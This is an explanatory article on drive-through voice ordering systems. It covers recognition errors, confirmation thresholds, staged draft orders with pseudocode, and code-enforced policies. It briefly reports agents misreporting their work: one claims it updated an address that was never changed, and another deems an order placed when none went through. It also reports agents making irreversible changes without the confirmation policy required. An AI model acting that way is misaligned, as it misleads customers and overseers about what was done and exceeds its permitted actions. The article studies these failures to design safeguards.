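# Holding Uncertain Speech Recognition for Human Confirmation in Ordering Systems

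## How a spoken order becomes a kitchen ticket

A voice ordering system is software that listens to a customer, works out what they want and enters it into a restaurant's sales system, a job otherwise done by an employee with a headset. The best-known examples are at fast-food drive-throughs. Taco Bell had voice ordering at more than 890 restaurants by July 2026, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026). These systems make mistakes, and one safeguard is to hold a doubtful order until somebody confirms it. How the software works determines where an order can be held and which mistakes that can prevent. One order can illustrate the process. A customer pulls up to the speaker and says, "Two cheeseburgers, one without onions, and fifteen nuggets."

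### From the microphone to the kitchen

The microphone picks up the customer along with the engine, the radio and the children in the back. A small program called a voice activity detector identifies which stretches of sound are speech and when the customer has finished talking. According to *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test for the language models inside voice agents, the detector sometimes splits one sentence into two or three messages. "One without onions" might then arrive in a message that doesn't mention a burger.

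Next the recognizer (engineers say automatic speech recognition, or ASR) turns the sound into words, and a parser maps the words to things on the menu. The parser's output should be something that a sales system can process directly, a requirement spelled out in *PIZZA* (2022), a public collection of pizza orders for testing parsers. Whatever the system takes the customer to have said, be it an item, a quantity or a modification, is a reading. For this order the readings should come out as:

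- 1 cheeseburger
- 1 cheeseburger, no onions
- 15 nuggets

Turning a spoken order into a kitchen ticket takes more than looking up words. If a customer orders two burgers and then asks for a change to "one", that burger is part of the two, so the ticket should list two burgers, not three. Whether "fifteen nuggets" means fifteen items or one box depends on how the restaurant sells them.

Customers also change their minds while ordering. *Transforming NLU with Babylon* (Varzaneh, Voladoddi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive-through system built at IBM and gives the example of someone who asks for two chocolate chip cookies, hesitates, and switches to peanut butter. The parser has to extract two additions and a deletion from that one turn. A separate dialogue manager then updates a running record of the order and triggers the spoken reply.

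Until that record reaches the kitchen or the payment system, it is a draft order, and anyone can still change it easily. Some sales software has a formal status for this. Square lets an application mark an order as a draft, and nobody can pay for it or fulfil it until the application changes the status to open. That change is the commit, the step that releases the order for charging or cooking. The order then goes through the point-of-sale system (the till and its software) to the kitchen screens. Intel (2024) describes this route for a drive-through system from the company Hi Auto.

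### Where errors get in

If the recognizer writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the draft order will contain fifty nuggets even when every later component works correctly. This error is harder to catch than many mishearings because another customer might really order fifty nuggets. Many other errors produce obvious nonsense. In *StarDrinks*, Zanon Boito, Brun and colleagues (2026) recorded people ordering from a coffee menu and found "a tall strawberry yogurt" transcribed as "a tool to roll over your gut", which matches no menu item.

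Even if the recognizer gets every word right, the parser can still take the onions off both burgers instead of just one (either one, since the burgers are otherwise identical). Varzaneh and colleagues show a real error of this kind, in which one of their parsers received "two scoop with sprinkles with medium waffle cone" and attached the "two" to the cone instead of the scoops.

Parsers are known to mishandle negations like "no onions", and how often they do so depends partly on the notation they write their output in. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, trained small language models on the PIZZA orders in six notations. The larger model added, lost or misplaced a negation with no outward sign of error in 2.0% of orders when it used the benchmark's own bracketed notation, and in 0.2% when it used plain words, much as a customer would say them.

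A ticket might include a cola that nobody mentioned, because recognizers can produce fluent text from noise such as a passing truck. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's widely used recognizer Whisper on sounds containing no speech. One version returned text for 40.3% of them, as quoted in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The voice activity detector, which should block such sounds before they reach the recognizer, also makes mistakes. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites one detector that correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a collection of everyday noises.

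Little of this invented text names food. It tends to consist of fillers, subtitle-style phrases and repeated acknowledgments, so noise becomes an item only if a second failure follows. Ahmed and colleagues report such a failure in a parser trained only on pizza orders, which turns "hehe hehe" into a pizza because it had no training examples of sentences that weren't orders. The acknowledgments are arguably worse, since a system could mistake an "okay" that nobody spoke for a customer's consent.

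### Models that go straight from speech to speech

Some systems replace the separate recognizer and parser with a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio, decides what to do and answers in audio, with no intermediate text to inspect. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes both this design and the chained pipeline, and recommends the chain to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages.

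Developers using OpenAI's voice model can get a transcript of the customer's words, but a separate recognizer produces it, and OpenAI tells them to treat it as "a rough guide". *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident" although the voice model had correctly understood "auto accident". The reverse can presumably happen too. If the transcript correctly showed fifteen nuggets but the model acted on fifty, a check of the transcript would miss the error.

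A speech-to-speech system can still keep a draft order, though. The model has to call a tool (a function in the restaurant's software) to add an item or place the order, and the software can hold that call just as it would hold a parser's output.

In tests so far, these models have mostly not understood speech better than chains. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with chains built around the same language model. One speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its chain. When both misclassified a news story's topic, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. With babble as loud as the speaker, Whisper-based chains held up better than every speech model tested. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) also found that chains were better at filling in the details of a tool call, a task close to taking an order. Neither comparison used food orders, and newer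 voice models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recognizer is its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words the customer spoke.

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The example order has eight words. If the recognizer writes "fifty" for "fifteen" and gets the rest right, the word error rate is 1/8, or 12.5%, but the order is badly wrong. If it writes "two cheeseburger one without onion fifteen nugget", it has substituted three words and dropped one, for a rate of 4/8, or 50%, but the kitchen can still cook the right food. The rate is also undefined for noise when nobody has spoken, because N is zero.

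A word error rate doesn't translate directly into a share of wrong orders. In the StarDrinks test, Whisper's word error rate on English orders was 9.2%. After seeing three worked examples, the language model GPT-4o turned 84.3% of Whisper's transcripts into completely correct orders, compared with 87.1% of perfect transcripts. Perfect transcripts would have removed fewer than three of the nearly sixteen percentage points of failure, and the rest came from parsing the transcripts into orders.

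### Scores, thresholds and gates

Along with the words, a speech recognizer can return a confidence score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that is meant to estimate how likely a reading is to be correct. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) treats the recognizer as a noisy sensor that also returns a score of this kind, based on how well the sound matched. The paper's system, NJFun, suggested things to do in New Jersey to callers, and after each answer it had to choose between confirming the answer it had recognized and carrying on.

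The simplest way to decide whether to accept a reading is to set a threshold, a score below which the system asks the customer, rejects the reading or hands over to an employee. If the threshold is 0.80 and the system mishears an order as "fifty nuggets" with a score of 0.62, it asks, and the customer corrects it. If the same wrong reading scored 0.91, the system would accept it, which is called a false accept. A false reject occurs when the system questions a correct reading, such as "fifteen" with a score of 0.75. Raising the threshold generally reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

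*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures the same trade-off by scoring the questions a system asks. "Confirmation precision" is the share of those questions that were necessary, and "confirmation recall" is the share of necessary questions that the system asked. An agent that asks about everything has perfect recall but frustrates customers with unnecessary questions.

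The parser can also cause false rejects. Ahmed and colleagues taught their models to reject anything that wasn't purely an order. This stopped the models from accepting "hehe hehe", but they also rejected between 2.1% and 10.1% of genuine orders, depending on the model and notation. With the plain-word notation, the larger model rejected 6.1% of orders containing a greeting, a "please" or a "thanks", compared with 2.6% of other orders.

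A confirmation gate holds a reading until a person approves it. OpenAI recommends one for voice purchases, in which the assistant states the amount, the target and the consequence, and calls the tool only after the customer clearly agrees. A gate can apply to every order or only to readings below the threshold.

A bounds check tests whether a quantity, price or total is within a permitted range, regardless of the recognizer's confidence. A limit of forty nuggets would stop the order for fifty, but a limit of sixty would let it through. A bounds check would also stop the 18,000 cups of water that a customer once ordered at a Taco Bell.

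### Who can check what

An automatic rule can instantly check every order against the menu, the prices and the limits, but it has no access to what the customer wanted. In *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) ran 1,357 text orders through one of their parsers. It got 1,197 exactly right and failed visibly on 111, by refusing them or by producing output that no program could read. For the remaining 49, it produced a well-formed order that differed from the one the customer had placed, for example by leaving out a coke. A format check passes all 49, and a bounds check would presumably pass most of them, since a meal without a coke breaks no limit.

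Only the customer knows whether the order should include a Coke, but they don't know what the draft order contains until the system reads it out or shows it on a screen. They also don't know whether the restaurant sells nuggets in packs of fifteen.

An employee knows that, and also knows that the fryer broke down ten minutes ago. An employee on a headset can listen to the customer, and one at the window can see whether the fifty nuggets are for one driver or a minibus full of children. This context makes employees the best judges of an order that is strange but possibly genuine. However, an employee who wasn't listening has no more information about the onions than the rule uses, and has to ask.

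### Before and after the commit

This checking helps most before the order is committed, because sales software makes corrections harder the later they are made. On the restaurant system Toast, an employee can remove an item that hasn't gone to the kitchen, according to Toast's *Void Items, Payments, and Checks*. Once it has gone, the employee must void it, a formal cancellation that leaves a record, and staff without the right permission need a manager's override, according to Toast's *Voiding Items Payments and Checks*. If the customer has already paid by card, the bank may take one to two weeks to release the money.

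The kitchen also has to learn of the correction. Shift4's SkyTab system doesn't allow edits to an item already sent, so the employee voids it and sends a corrected one, and the kitchen screen can show the old item struck through on a red background. MealSuite warns that its till doesn't pass such changes on to the kitchen system, so somebody has to go and tell the cooks. By then the second burger may be on the grill without its onions, and the restaurant loses the ingredients and the time it takes to make another.

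Correcting an order after the commit isn't always much more disruptive than correcting it before. A sealed bottle of water can go back in the fridge after the commit, and even an earlier correction at the speaker keeps the cars behind waiting.

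## How often spoken orders are misheard or misunderstood

On clean recordings, the best speech recognizers now make about five errors per hundred words. When the microphone is a few metres away and other people are talking, even the best make nearly forty. A system can also misunderstand an order after recognizing every word correctly.

### Clean, noisy and distant speech

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of speech recognizers by their average word error rate on English recordings of audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls and speeches. In March 2026 a recognizer from Cohere led the ranking with 5.42%, and the largest version of Whisper had 7.44%. By November the leaders had reached about 4.4%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The top system's error rate was about 2% when people read aloud and 5–12%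 when they spoke spontaneously. People ordering food speak spontaneously, so the 5–12% range is the better guide for ordering systems.

Live services can look worse than this. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed one person's scripted messages to eleven live services in October and November 2026. In a quiet room, the services' error rates ran from 6.9% to 13.6% with default settings. Some of the difference arises because the leaderboard converts number words to digits before scoring, whereas Mansoor and colleagues counted "seven" as an error if the script had "7". OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe wrote 45% of the script's digits-form numbers as words. It had recognized those numbers correctly, and an ordering system's parser could handle either form.

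Noise and distance cause far more recognition errors. To isolate their effects, in *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded fifteen people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the same speech would reach a microphone across furnished rooms with varying amounts of background noise. The figures below are for the fifteen leading open systems.

| Condition | Average word error rate | Best and worst system |
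|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8% and 5.4% |
| At a distance, light noise | 10.1% | 6.7% and 15.1% |
| At a distance, moderate noise | 20.5% | 13.9% and 29.5% |
| At a distance, heavy noise | 41.3% | 28.4% and 57.0% |

"Heavy noise" here means that the speech had at most about four times the power of the noise, and sometimes slightly less power than the noise. The best and worst systems differ by fewer than two percentage points close to the microphone, but by nearly 29 in heavy noise. A restaurant would therefore learn very little from a clean-speech ranking about how well a recognizer would work at the speaker post.

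The speakers were in living rooms, offices and restaurants, about four metres from the microphone on average. A driver at a drive-through usually sits closer but has an engine running, so the percentages don't transfer directly. Still, there's no obvious reason to expect engine noise to cause fewer recognition errors than air conditioning does.

Mansoor and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy in the commercial services. On recordings from a distant microphone in a room where several other people were talking, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. Google's Gemini returned nothing within thirty seconds for 67 of the 100 clips, and had an error rate of 40.3% on the rest. Customers are less likely to notice a missing phrase such as "no onions" than a missing reply, because the rest of the order still makes sense.

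### Accents and dialects

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues found that commercial recognizers performed disproportionately poorly for Black speakers, according to the review *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025). The recognizers they tested are now several generations old, and it is reasonable to hope that much larger models trained on far more speech have closed the gap.

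Newer speech recognition systems have mostly not narrowed the accuracy gap between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, it compared a standard accent with the accent the systems handled worst. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream US and Vietnamese English. The gap narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those two, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still had a gap of 10 points.

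Each of these figures is for the worst-served accent, so they overstate the problem a typical accented customer would face. For some minority accents, the error rate also rose from one generation of systems to the next, by as much as 65 points. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the systems' technical reports accounted for accent diversity at all, so a developer could release a system that had got worse for Vietnamese speakers without noticing.

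Most of that comparison concerns people who learned English as a second language, so it doesn't directly update the 2020 finding. For African American English, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites 2024 tests in which performance was still uneven, including for Whisper. The paper treats it as an open question whether more data and larger models will remove the remaining disparity, or whether that disparity comes from particular features of the dialect and how they combine.

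### Words that nobody said

A recognizer can also add words that nobody said. Whisper generates its transcript piece by piece, with each piece based on both the audio and the text so far. If the audio contains no words, the earlier text can still lead it to produce more, which would help explain why it sometimes repeats a phrase over and over.

To find out how often this happens, Barański and colleagues assembled 301,317 files of noise and silence, using the files' tags to remove anything that might include a human voice. The 40.3% that they found for Whisper's large-v3 version is not the highest rate on record. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, got text from the same version for 86.88% of their own non-speech clips. The rate evidently depends a great deal on the sounds, and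 neither figure is an estimate for idling engines. (A car radio is a different problem, since somebody really is speaking and the recognizer may transcribe them perfectly.)

Invented text is much rarer when a person is talking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites a 2024 study in which about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained something with no basis in the recording. The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses, which is a problem for drive-throughs, where customers stop to read the menu.

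Heavy noise can make a speech recognizer add words that nobody said, even while somebody is speaking. In the noisiest condition that Saini and colleagues tested, the two smallest versions of Whisper had word error rates of 117% and 137%, meaning they made more errors than there were spoken words. Most of these errors were additions, such as repeated phrases and made-up sentences.

Aparin and colleagues cut this rate on their clips from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting Whisper's internal activity as it processed the sound, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. A voice activity detector is the more common defence, but it can also discard customers' speech. When Mansoor and colleagues put one in front of Whisper, the error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. In a larger test with 107 speakers, the version with the detector had an error rate of 1.0% on normal voices and 42.9%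 on whispers. Few people whisper into a drive-through speaker, but a detector might cause similar errors with a quiet voice from the passenger seat.

### Names, numbers and codes

A speech recognition service can have a low word error rate and still get the most important words wrong. In the messages that Mansoor and colleagues tested, Deepgram transcribed 81.4% of the words in names correctly, compared with 91.1% of other words. Names made up so little of the text that this gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to Deepgram's overall error rate. The other services had smaller gaps, which could be due to chance.

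Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had annotators review 242 telecom and retail conversations with voice agents. Recognition errors fell mainly on names, order numbers, phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses. In the telecom conversations, the system often got phone numbers wrong even when customers gave them in the format it had asked for, and customers ended up repeating themselves or going to a human agent. Spelling out a name sometimes didn't help. These are the annotators' observations, not a count of errors by type, but they fit what more controlled tests have found.

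*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve voice agents on 213 scenarios, five times each, with software playing the caller. Callers had to give names, dates and codes for tasks such as rebooking a flight or getting help from an IT desk. Among the agents that used a separate speech recognizer, one recognizer transcribed nearly all of these details correctly, while the others transcribed between 59% and 78% correctly. One wrong character makes a confirmation code useless but barely changes the recognizer's word error rate.

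The agents verified the caller's identity in 60% to 93% of conversations, depending on the agent. Mishearing accounts for only part of the failures, because some agents stopped responding. One agent verified 85% of callers overall, but 94% when Bogavelli and colleagues counted only the conversations that reached a proper end. In five of the seven agents built as chains, more than half of these silences came after a reply of fewer than five words, often one like "Yes, that's correct", which is also what a customer would say to confirm an order.

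Agents also misread details aloud. One consistently pronounced the airport code LAX as "LEX", and another dropped the last digit of a ten-digit number. A caller can't usually tell from context that a code is wrong. Similarly, a drive-through system could have fifteen nuggets in the draft order but read out fifty, and the customer would object even though the draft was correct.

Food orders should be easier to recognize than confirmation codes in one respect, because a menu is a short list that a developer can give the recognizer in advance (Deepgram offers a custom-vocabulary option, which Mansoor's test left off). The menu doesn't help the recognizer tell "fifteen" from "fifty", though, or transcribe a phone number for a loyalty account.

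### Right words, wrong order

GPT-4o got about 13% of the StarDrinks coffee orders wrong even with perfect transcripts. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap between accurate transcription and correct action in longer conversations. Their 278 tasks came from retail, airline and telecom customer service, and included exchanging an item and changing a flight. A language model with a synthetic voice played the customer. The agent used software tools to look things up and change records, and passed if it left the database in the correct final state.

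The tests covered speech-to-speech models that OpenAI, Google and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026. In the clean condition, customers spoke with American accents, without background noise or interruptions. The realistic condition added other accents, street and indoor noise, gaps in the audio, interruptions, coughs, and remarks to other people such as "hold on".

| | All tasks | Retail tasks |
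|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in text | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1, in text | 54% | 76% |
| Voice agents, clean audio | 31–51% | 45–71% |
| Voice agents, realistic audio | 26–38% | 30–45% |

Much of the drop from 85% to 51% comes from having less time to reason rather than from mishearing. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, while a voice agent has about a second. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, passed 54% of the tasks in text, only three points more than the best voice agent in clean audio.

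Retail tasks, which include changing orders, are the closest to a drive-through. OpenAI's agent passed 71% of these tasks in clean audio, not far behind GPT-4.1, but only 45% in realistic audio. Ray and colleagues added the difficulties one at a time to measure the effect of each. On average over the three agents, noise lowered the pass rate by 4 percentage points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and accents by 10. With accents, xAI's agent fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell by only one point. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the exact sizes of their effects should be read with some caution.

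Speech-to-speech models aren't always the fragile ones. Bogavelli and colleagues gave their callers a French accent and coffee-shop noise at the same time, and chained agents completed 19 percentage points fewer tasks on average. The speech-to-speech agents lost no more than five. Billa's comparison had found chains holding up better in babble, so which design copes better seems to depend on the models and the task. (The French accent was a single voice, which makes this a fairly narrow test of accents.)

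The most useful part of *τ-Voice* for designing a safeguard is its failure analysis. Two people labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed conversations. Each task was doable, because either two text models had passed it or most voice agents had passed it in clean audio.

| First critical error | Tasks that most voice agents failed even in clean audio | Tasks that most failed only in realistic audio |
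|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 13 | 16 |
| Transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Hallucination by the agent | 6 | 6 |
| Agent unresponsive or out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Mistake by the simulated customer | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

The reasoning errors included losing track of a request and completing only some of its parts. In one hallucination, the agent told the customer it had updated their shipping address when it hadn't changed the record. The most common obstacle in both groups was verifying the customer's identity, which an ordinary burger order doesn't require.

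Surprisingly, reasoning errors were as common as transcription errors in the tasks whose failure was attributed to noise and accents. Interruptions and repeated attempts may make a conversation harder to follow, even for a model that recognizes the words correctly. Some of the 16 reasoning errors might also have occurred by chance in clean audio, because an agent that passes a task once may fail it on the next attempt with the same audio. Bogavelli and colleagues found this to be very common. For the median agent, the share of scenarios it passed at least once in five attempts was 44 percentage points higher than its estimated chance of passing all five.

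Either way, those errors would remain with a better recognizer, or with a confidence score that measured only how well the sound matched the words. Bogavelli and colleagues happened to test two agents with the same recognizer and similar accuracy on names and codes. The agent using GPT-5.4 completed 61% of its tasks, and the one using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

### How small errors add up

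The order for two cheeseburgers, one without onions, and fifteen nuggets has six details to get right. There are the burgers, the number of burgers, the missing onions, the fact that only one burger loses them, the nuggets and the number of nuggets. Suppose a system gets each detail right 97% of the time, and that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole order is right is then

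0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

If a system had a 97% chance of getting each detail right, independently of the others, about one in six orders with six details would contain a mistake. A family's order with twelve details would be entirely right only 69% of the time. To get 99% of six-detail orders right, the system would need to get each detail right about 99.8% of the time.

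Real errors aren't independent. A passing truck can drown out three details at once, and a parser that misidentifies which burger the customer means may get everything about it wrong. In the whispering test by Mansoor and colleagues, the four recognizers that did poorly lost most or all of a few messages and did much better on the rest.

If errors cluster like this, more orders have no errors at all. The share of correct orders would be 97% if the same 3% of orders contained every error, and 82% if no order had more than one. The 83% figure, which assumes errors are independent, is therefore close to the lowest that 97% accuracy per detail can produce.

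But some customers can also get more errors than others. Say a system gets 99% of details right for nine customers in ten, and 79% for the tenth, whose accent it handles badly. Its average is still 97% per detail. With six details per order, it gets about 87% of orders completely right, which looks better than the 83% expected if errors were spread evenly. But it gets only 24% of the tenth customer's orders completely right, compared with 94% for the other nine.

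## Keeping a draft order separate from the action

Ordering software needs a place to hold a doubtful reading and a rule for when to release it. Programmers call this staging. The software gives each item in the draft order a state that only certain events can change. It then refuses requests to commit the order until a person has approved the items.

### Five states

An item is *heard* when the parser first adds it to the draft order. It becomes *doubtful* if its confidence score is below the threshold or its quantity is outside the permitted range. It becomes *confirmed* when a person approves it, and *committed* on commit. An item that the customer removes or replaces is *cancelled*.

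| Change of state | Event | Who or what can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| New → heard | A reading arrives | Parser or language model |
| Heard → doubtful | The reading fails a check | Ordering software |
| Heard or doubtful → confirmed | Somebody approves the item | Customer or employee |
| Heard, doubtful or confirmed → cancelled | Somebody removes or replaces the item | Customer or employee |
| Confirmed → committed | The till accepts the order | Ordering software |
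| Committed → cancelled | Void or refund | Employee |

The language model that talks to the customer can add readings and request a commit, but it can't confirm anything.

Commercial systems handle similar events. With the voice agent that Google sells to restaurants, customers can change the same order by speaking or tapping a screen, according to Google Cloud's *Food Ordering AI Agent concepts*. Google Cloud's *Method* reference page for the agent lists the events that a restaurant's software can report to it, including a car driving off, an employee cutting in and the till rejecting particular items.

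The rules fit into a short piece of pseudocode, which leaves out employee approvals, timeouts and voids.

```
add(item):
    item.id = a new id
    if item.score < threshold or item.quantity is out of range:
        item.state = DOUBTFUL
    else:
        item.state = HEARD
    draft[item.id] = item

replace(old_id, item):
    if draft[old_id] is COMMITTED, or item is not on the menu: refuse
    draft[old_id].state = CANCELLED
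    add(item)

question_finished(ids):      # the speaker has read these items out
    asked = ids

customer_agrees():
    for each id in asked:
        if draft[id].state is HEARD or DOUBTFUL:
            draft[id].state = CONFIRMED
    asked = none             # each "yes" works once

commit():
    items = everything in the draft that is not CANCELLED
    if there are no items, or any item is not CONFIRMED: refuse
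    if the till accepts the items: set them all to COMMITTED
```

If the misheard "fifty nuggets" scores below the threshold, the software stores the item as doubtful, and any attempt to commit the order now fails. The system asks about the nuggets, the customer says "no, fifteen", and `replace` cancels the old item and adds a new one. Then the system reads out the whole order, the customer agrees, and the commit succeeds.

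The `asked` list fills only after the question has finished playing. In one of the simulated conversations from Ray and colleagues, the customer murmurs "mm-hmm" while the agent is partway through asking whether they want an exchange. People make that noise to show they're listening. Software that took it for a "yes" would have recorded consent to a question the customer hadn't heard in full.

The list also ties each "yes" to particular items. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed test conversations with a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, how much caffeine it contains and whether it's stronger than a latte, then says "ok cool, just confirm my order". In the tests, the agent repeatedly lost track of what the customer was confirming. With ids, a "yes" can confirm only items the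 system has read out, so a cola added since then stays unconfirmed.

### One item or the whole order

The pseudocode releases nothing until every item is confirmed. A restaurant could instead release each item as it is confirmed, so that the cooks can start on the burgers while the customer clarifies the nuggets. This saves some time, but if the customer then decides on only one burger, the restaurant has to void the other instead of editing the draft. Holding the whole order is the safer default, and little time is lost if one short question settles the doubtful item.

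An ordering system also needs a rule for how much a single "yes" covers, and the choice of rule changes how well the system appears to perform. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a language model on typed customer-service tasks that required it to follow a written policy when changing bookings and orders. If every change needs its own "yes", 30.8% of the model's changes to retail orders broke the policy. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, 13.6% did. For food orders, one "yes" to a list the customer has just heard seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't cover items added afterwards.

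### When nobody answers

A television advert for Amazon's Echo speaker included the words "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food", and one viewer complained that their Echo had started an order. The UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, didn't uphold the complaint. Amazon had explained that customers must actively confirm such a purchase, and that it automatically cancels any they don't confirm.

Automatic cancellation makes sense when nobody asked for the item, as with the cat food. At a drive-through, a customer who doesn't answer is probably talking to a passenger and still wants lunch, so it's better to leave the item unconfirmed, repeat the question and then call an employee. In either case, a timeout shouldn't move the item closer to being committed.

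A car leaving the speaker is harder to interpret, because customers also drive forward when they think they've finished. Google Cloud lets the restaurant's software attach a reason to a drive-off event, and gives "order completed" and "unexpected driveoff" as examples. If the nuggets are still unconfirmed when the car moves, an employee can ask about them at the window.

### Replacing a reading

*Drive-Thru Example*, sample code published by the voice-agent software company LiveKit, gives every item in an order its own id. Two cheeseburgers are separate entries, so the model can remove one and keep the other. To make the fries larger, the model removes the old entry and adds a new one.

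Changing small fries to large takes two steps, adding the large and removing the small, and either can fail. If the model adds the large fries but doesn't remove the small ones, the customer gets both. If it removes the small ones and the new entry then fails a check, the customer may get none. The `replace` step in the pseudocode avoids this by checking the new item before it cancels the old one. Zhang and colleagues list phantom items in the cart among the coffee agent's recurring defects.

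Speech recognition can also get a removal wrong, and customers may not notice a missing item in a read-back. Starting the order again removes every item, and the Google Cloud agent has a separate step for asking the customer to confirm that.

### What can still be undone

After the commit, an employee can void or refund an item, but the pseudocode does not allow it to be edited. How much of a mistake the employee can undo depends on which part of the commit has happened. At a drive-through that takes payment at the window, the kitchen may have cooked fifty nuggets before the customer pays, so the employee can correct the bill but can't prevent the waste. Google Cloud separates "finalize", which the agent requests when the customer has finished ordering, from "submit", which it requests once it has the payment details. A restaurant could check the order one last time between the two.

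The software should mark an item as committed only when the till has accepted it, not when the model reports success. In one test in *ClawBench* (2026), an agent put a Big Mac and twenty nuggets in the cart of a food-ordering website and concluded that both were correct. Its final request left out the cart's id, and no order went through.

### Instructions or code

If a developer only instructs the language model to get the customer's agreement before placing an order, the model will usually, but not always, comply. When it doesn't, the unconfirmed order goes through and looks like any other.

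LiveKit's sample code uses both methods. The code restricts the model to ids on the menu, and if a customer orders a drink that comes in several sizes without choosing one, it returns an error with an instruction to ask for the size. The model is also instructed to "Never infer or assume the drink" in a meal. The code checks that the drink exists but can't check that the customer asked for it, so a cola that the model adds on its own passes every check. If the model picks a size that a meal's drink doesn't come in, the code drops the size and adds the drink anyway.

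Rules that exist only as instructions to a language model are common. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 23 systems built around language models. Of the constraints written into prompts, 67% were only requests to the model, and ordinary code could have decided 268 of them.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of enforcing a policy in code. They first gave a fairly small model from Google's Gemma 4 family the whole policy in its instructions. Its most common failure, with both airline bookings and retail orders, was making irreversible changes without the confirmation the policy required. They then put the rules into code that checked every change before it happened.

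| | Changes that broke the policy, instructions only | With rules in code | Tasks completed, instructions only | With rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Both differences in completed tasks could be due to chance. In the airline tasks, the model made only a third as many changes because the code rejected most of its attempts. In the retail tasks, it made almost as many changes as before, so the code can't have reduced violations there just by stopping the model from acting.

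A stronger model would presumably break fewer rules, but it would still break some. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran the same airline tasks with coded checks, such as whether a ticket was eligible for cancellation. The checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed nearly the same gain. With the much stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test.

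Code enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. Reddy and colleagues wrote a baggage check that blocked 42 changes, 40 of which were correct. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn the policy into rules, and it turned "authenticate the user" into a rule that also blocked the tools for looking the user up, so no conversation could have got past it. Their software caught this before the test. A rule also protects only the tools it is attached to. Most of the remaining unconfirmed retail changes came from a tool for changing the customer's address, which the confirmation rule didn't cover.

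Zhang and colleagues found that the coffee agent's explicit confirmation gate sometimes let an order through without a clear "confirm". After a fix, they found that a clear "confirm" sometimes failed to place the order.

Code also can't easily tell whether "yeah, go on then" means yes. If the model that submits the order also reports the customer's consent, it can report consent that nobody gave. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by taking facts only from the customer's turns and from tool results. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second language model read the conversation before each change, which should handle loosely worded answers better. But when Yu and colleagues rebuilt that method, it made conversations take 74% longer on average, a serious drawback with a line of cars waiting. A reasonable compromise is to let a model interpret the customer's answer, but have code check that the confirmation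 question came first and that the answer came from the customer.

### Vehicle voice commands

Car voice assistants also have to decide whether to act on a command or hold it. For example, unlocking the doors is fine in a car park but dangerous at highway speed. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether language models make this decision correctly. In each of its 202 scenarios, the model receives a written command, the speaker's role, what the car is doing and which functions are available, and has to choose one of seven decisions.

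| Decision | When it is right | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The command is safe, clear and authorized | 41 |
| Refuse | It is unsafe or the speaker has no authority | 57 |
| Clarify | It is ambiguous or incomplete | 20 |
| Require confirmation | It may be fine but needs explicit approval | 20 |
| Require manual control | The driver should do it by hand | 20 |
| Emergency response | Somebody needs urgent help | 16 |
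| No tool call | The car has no such function | 28 |

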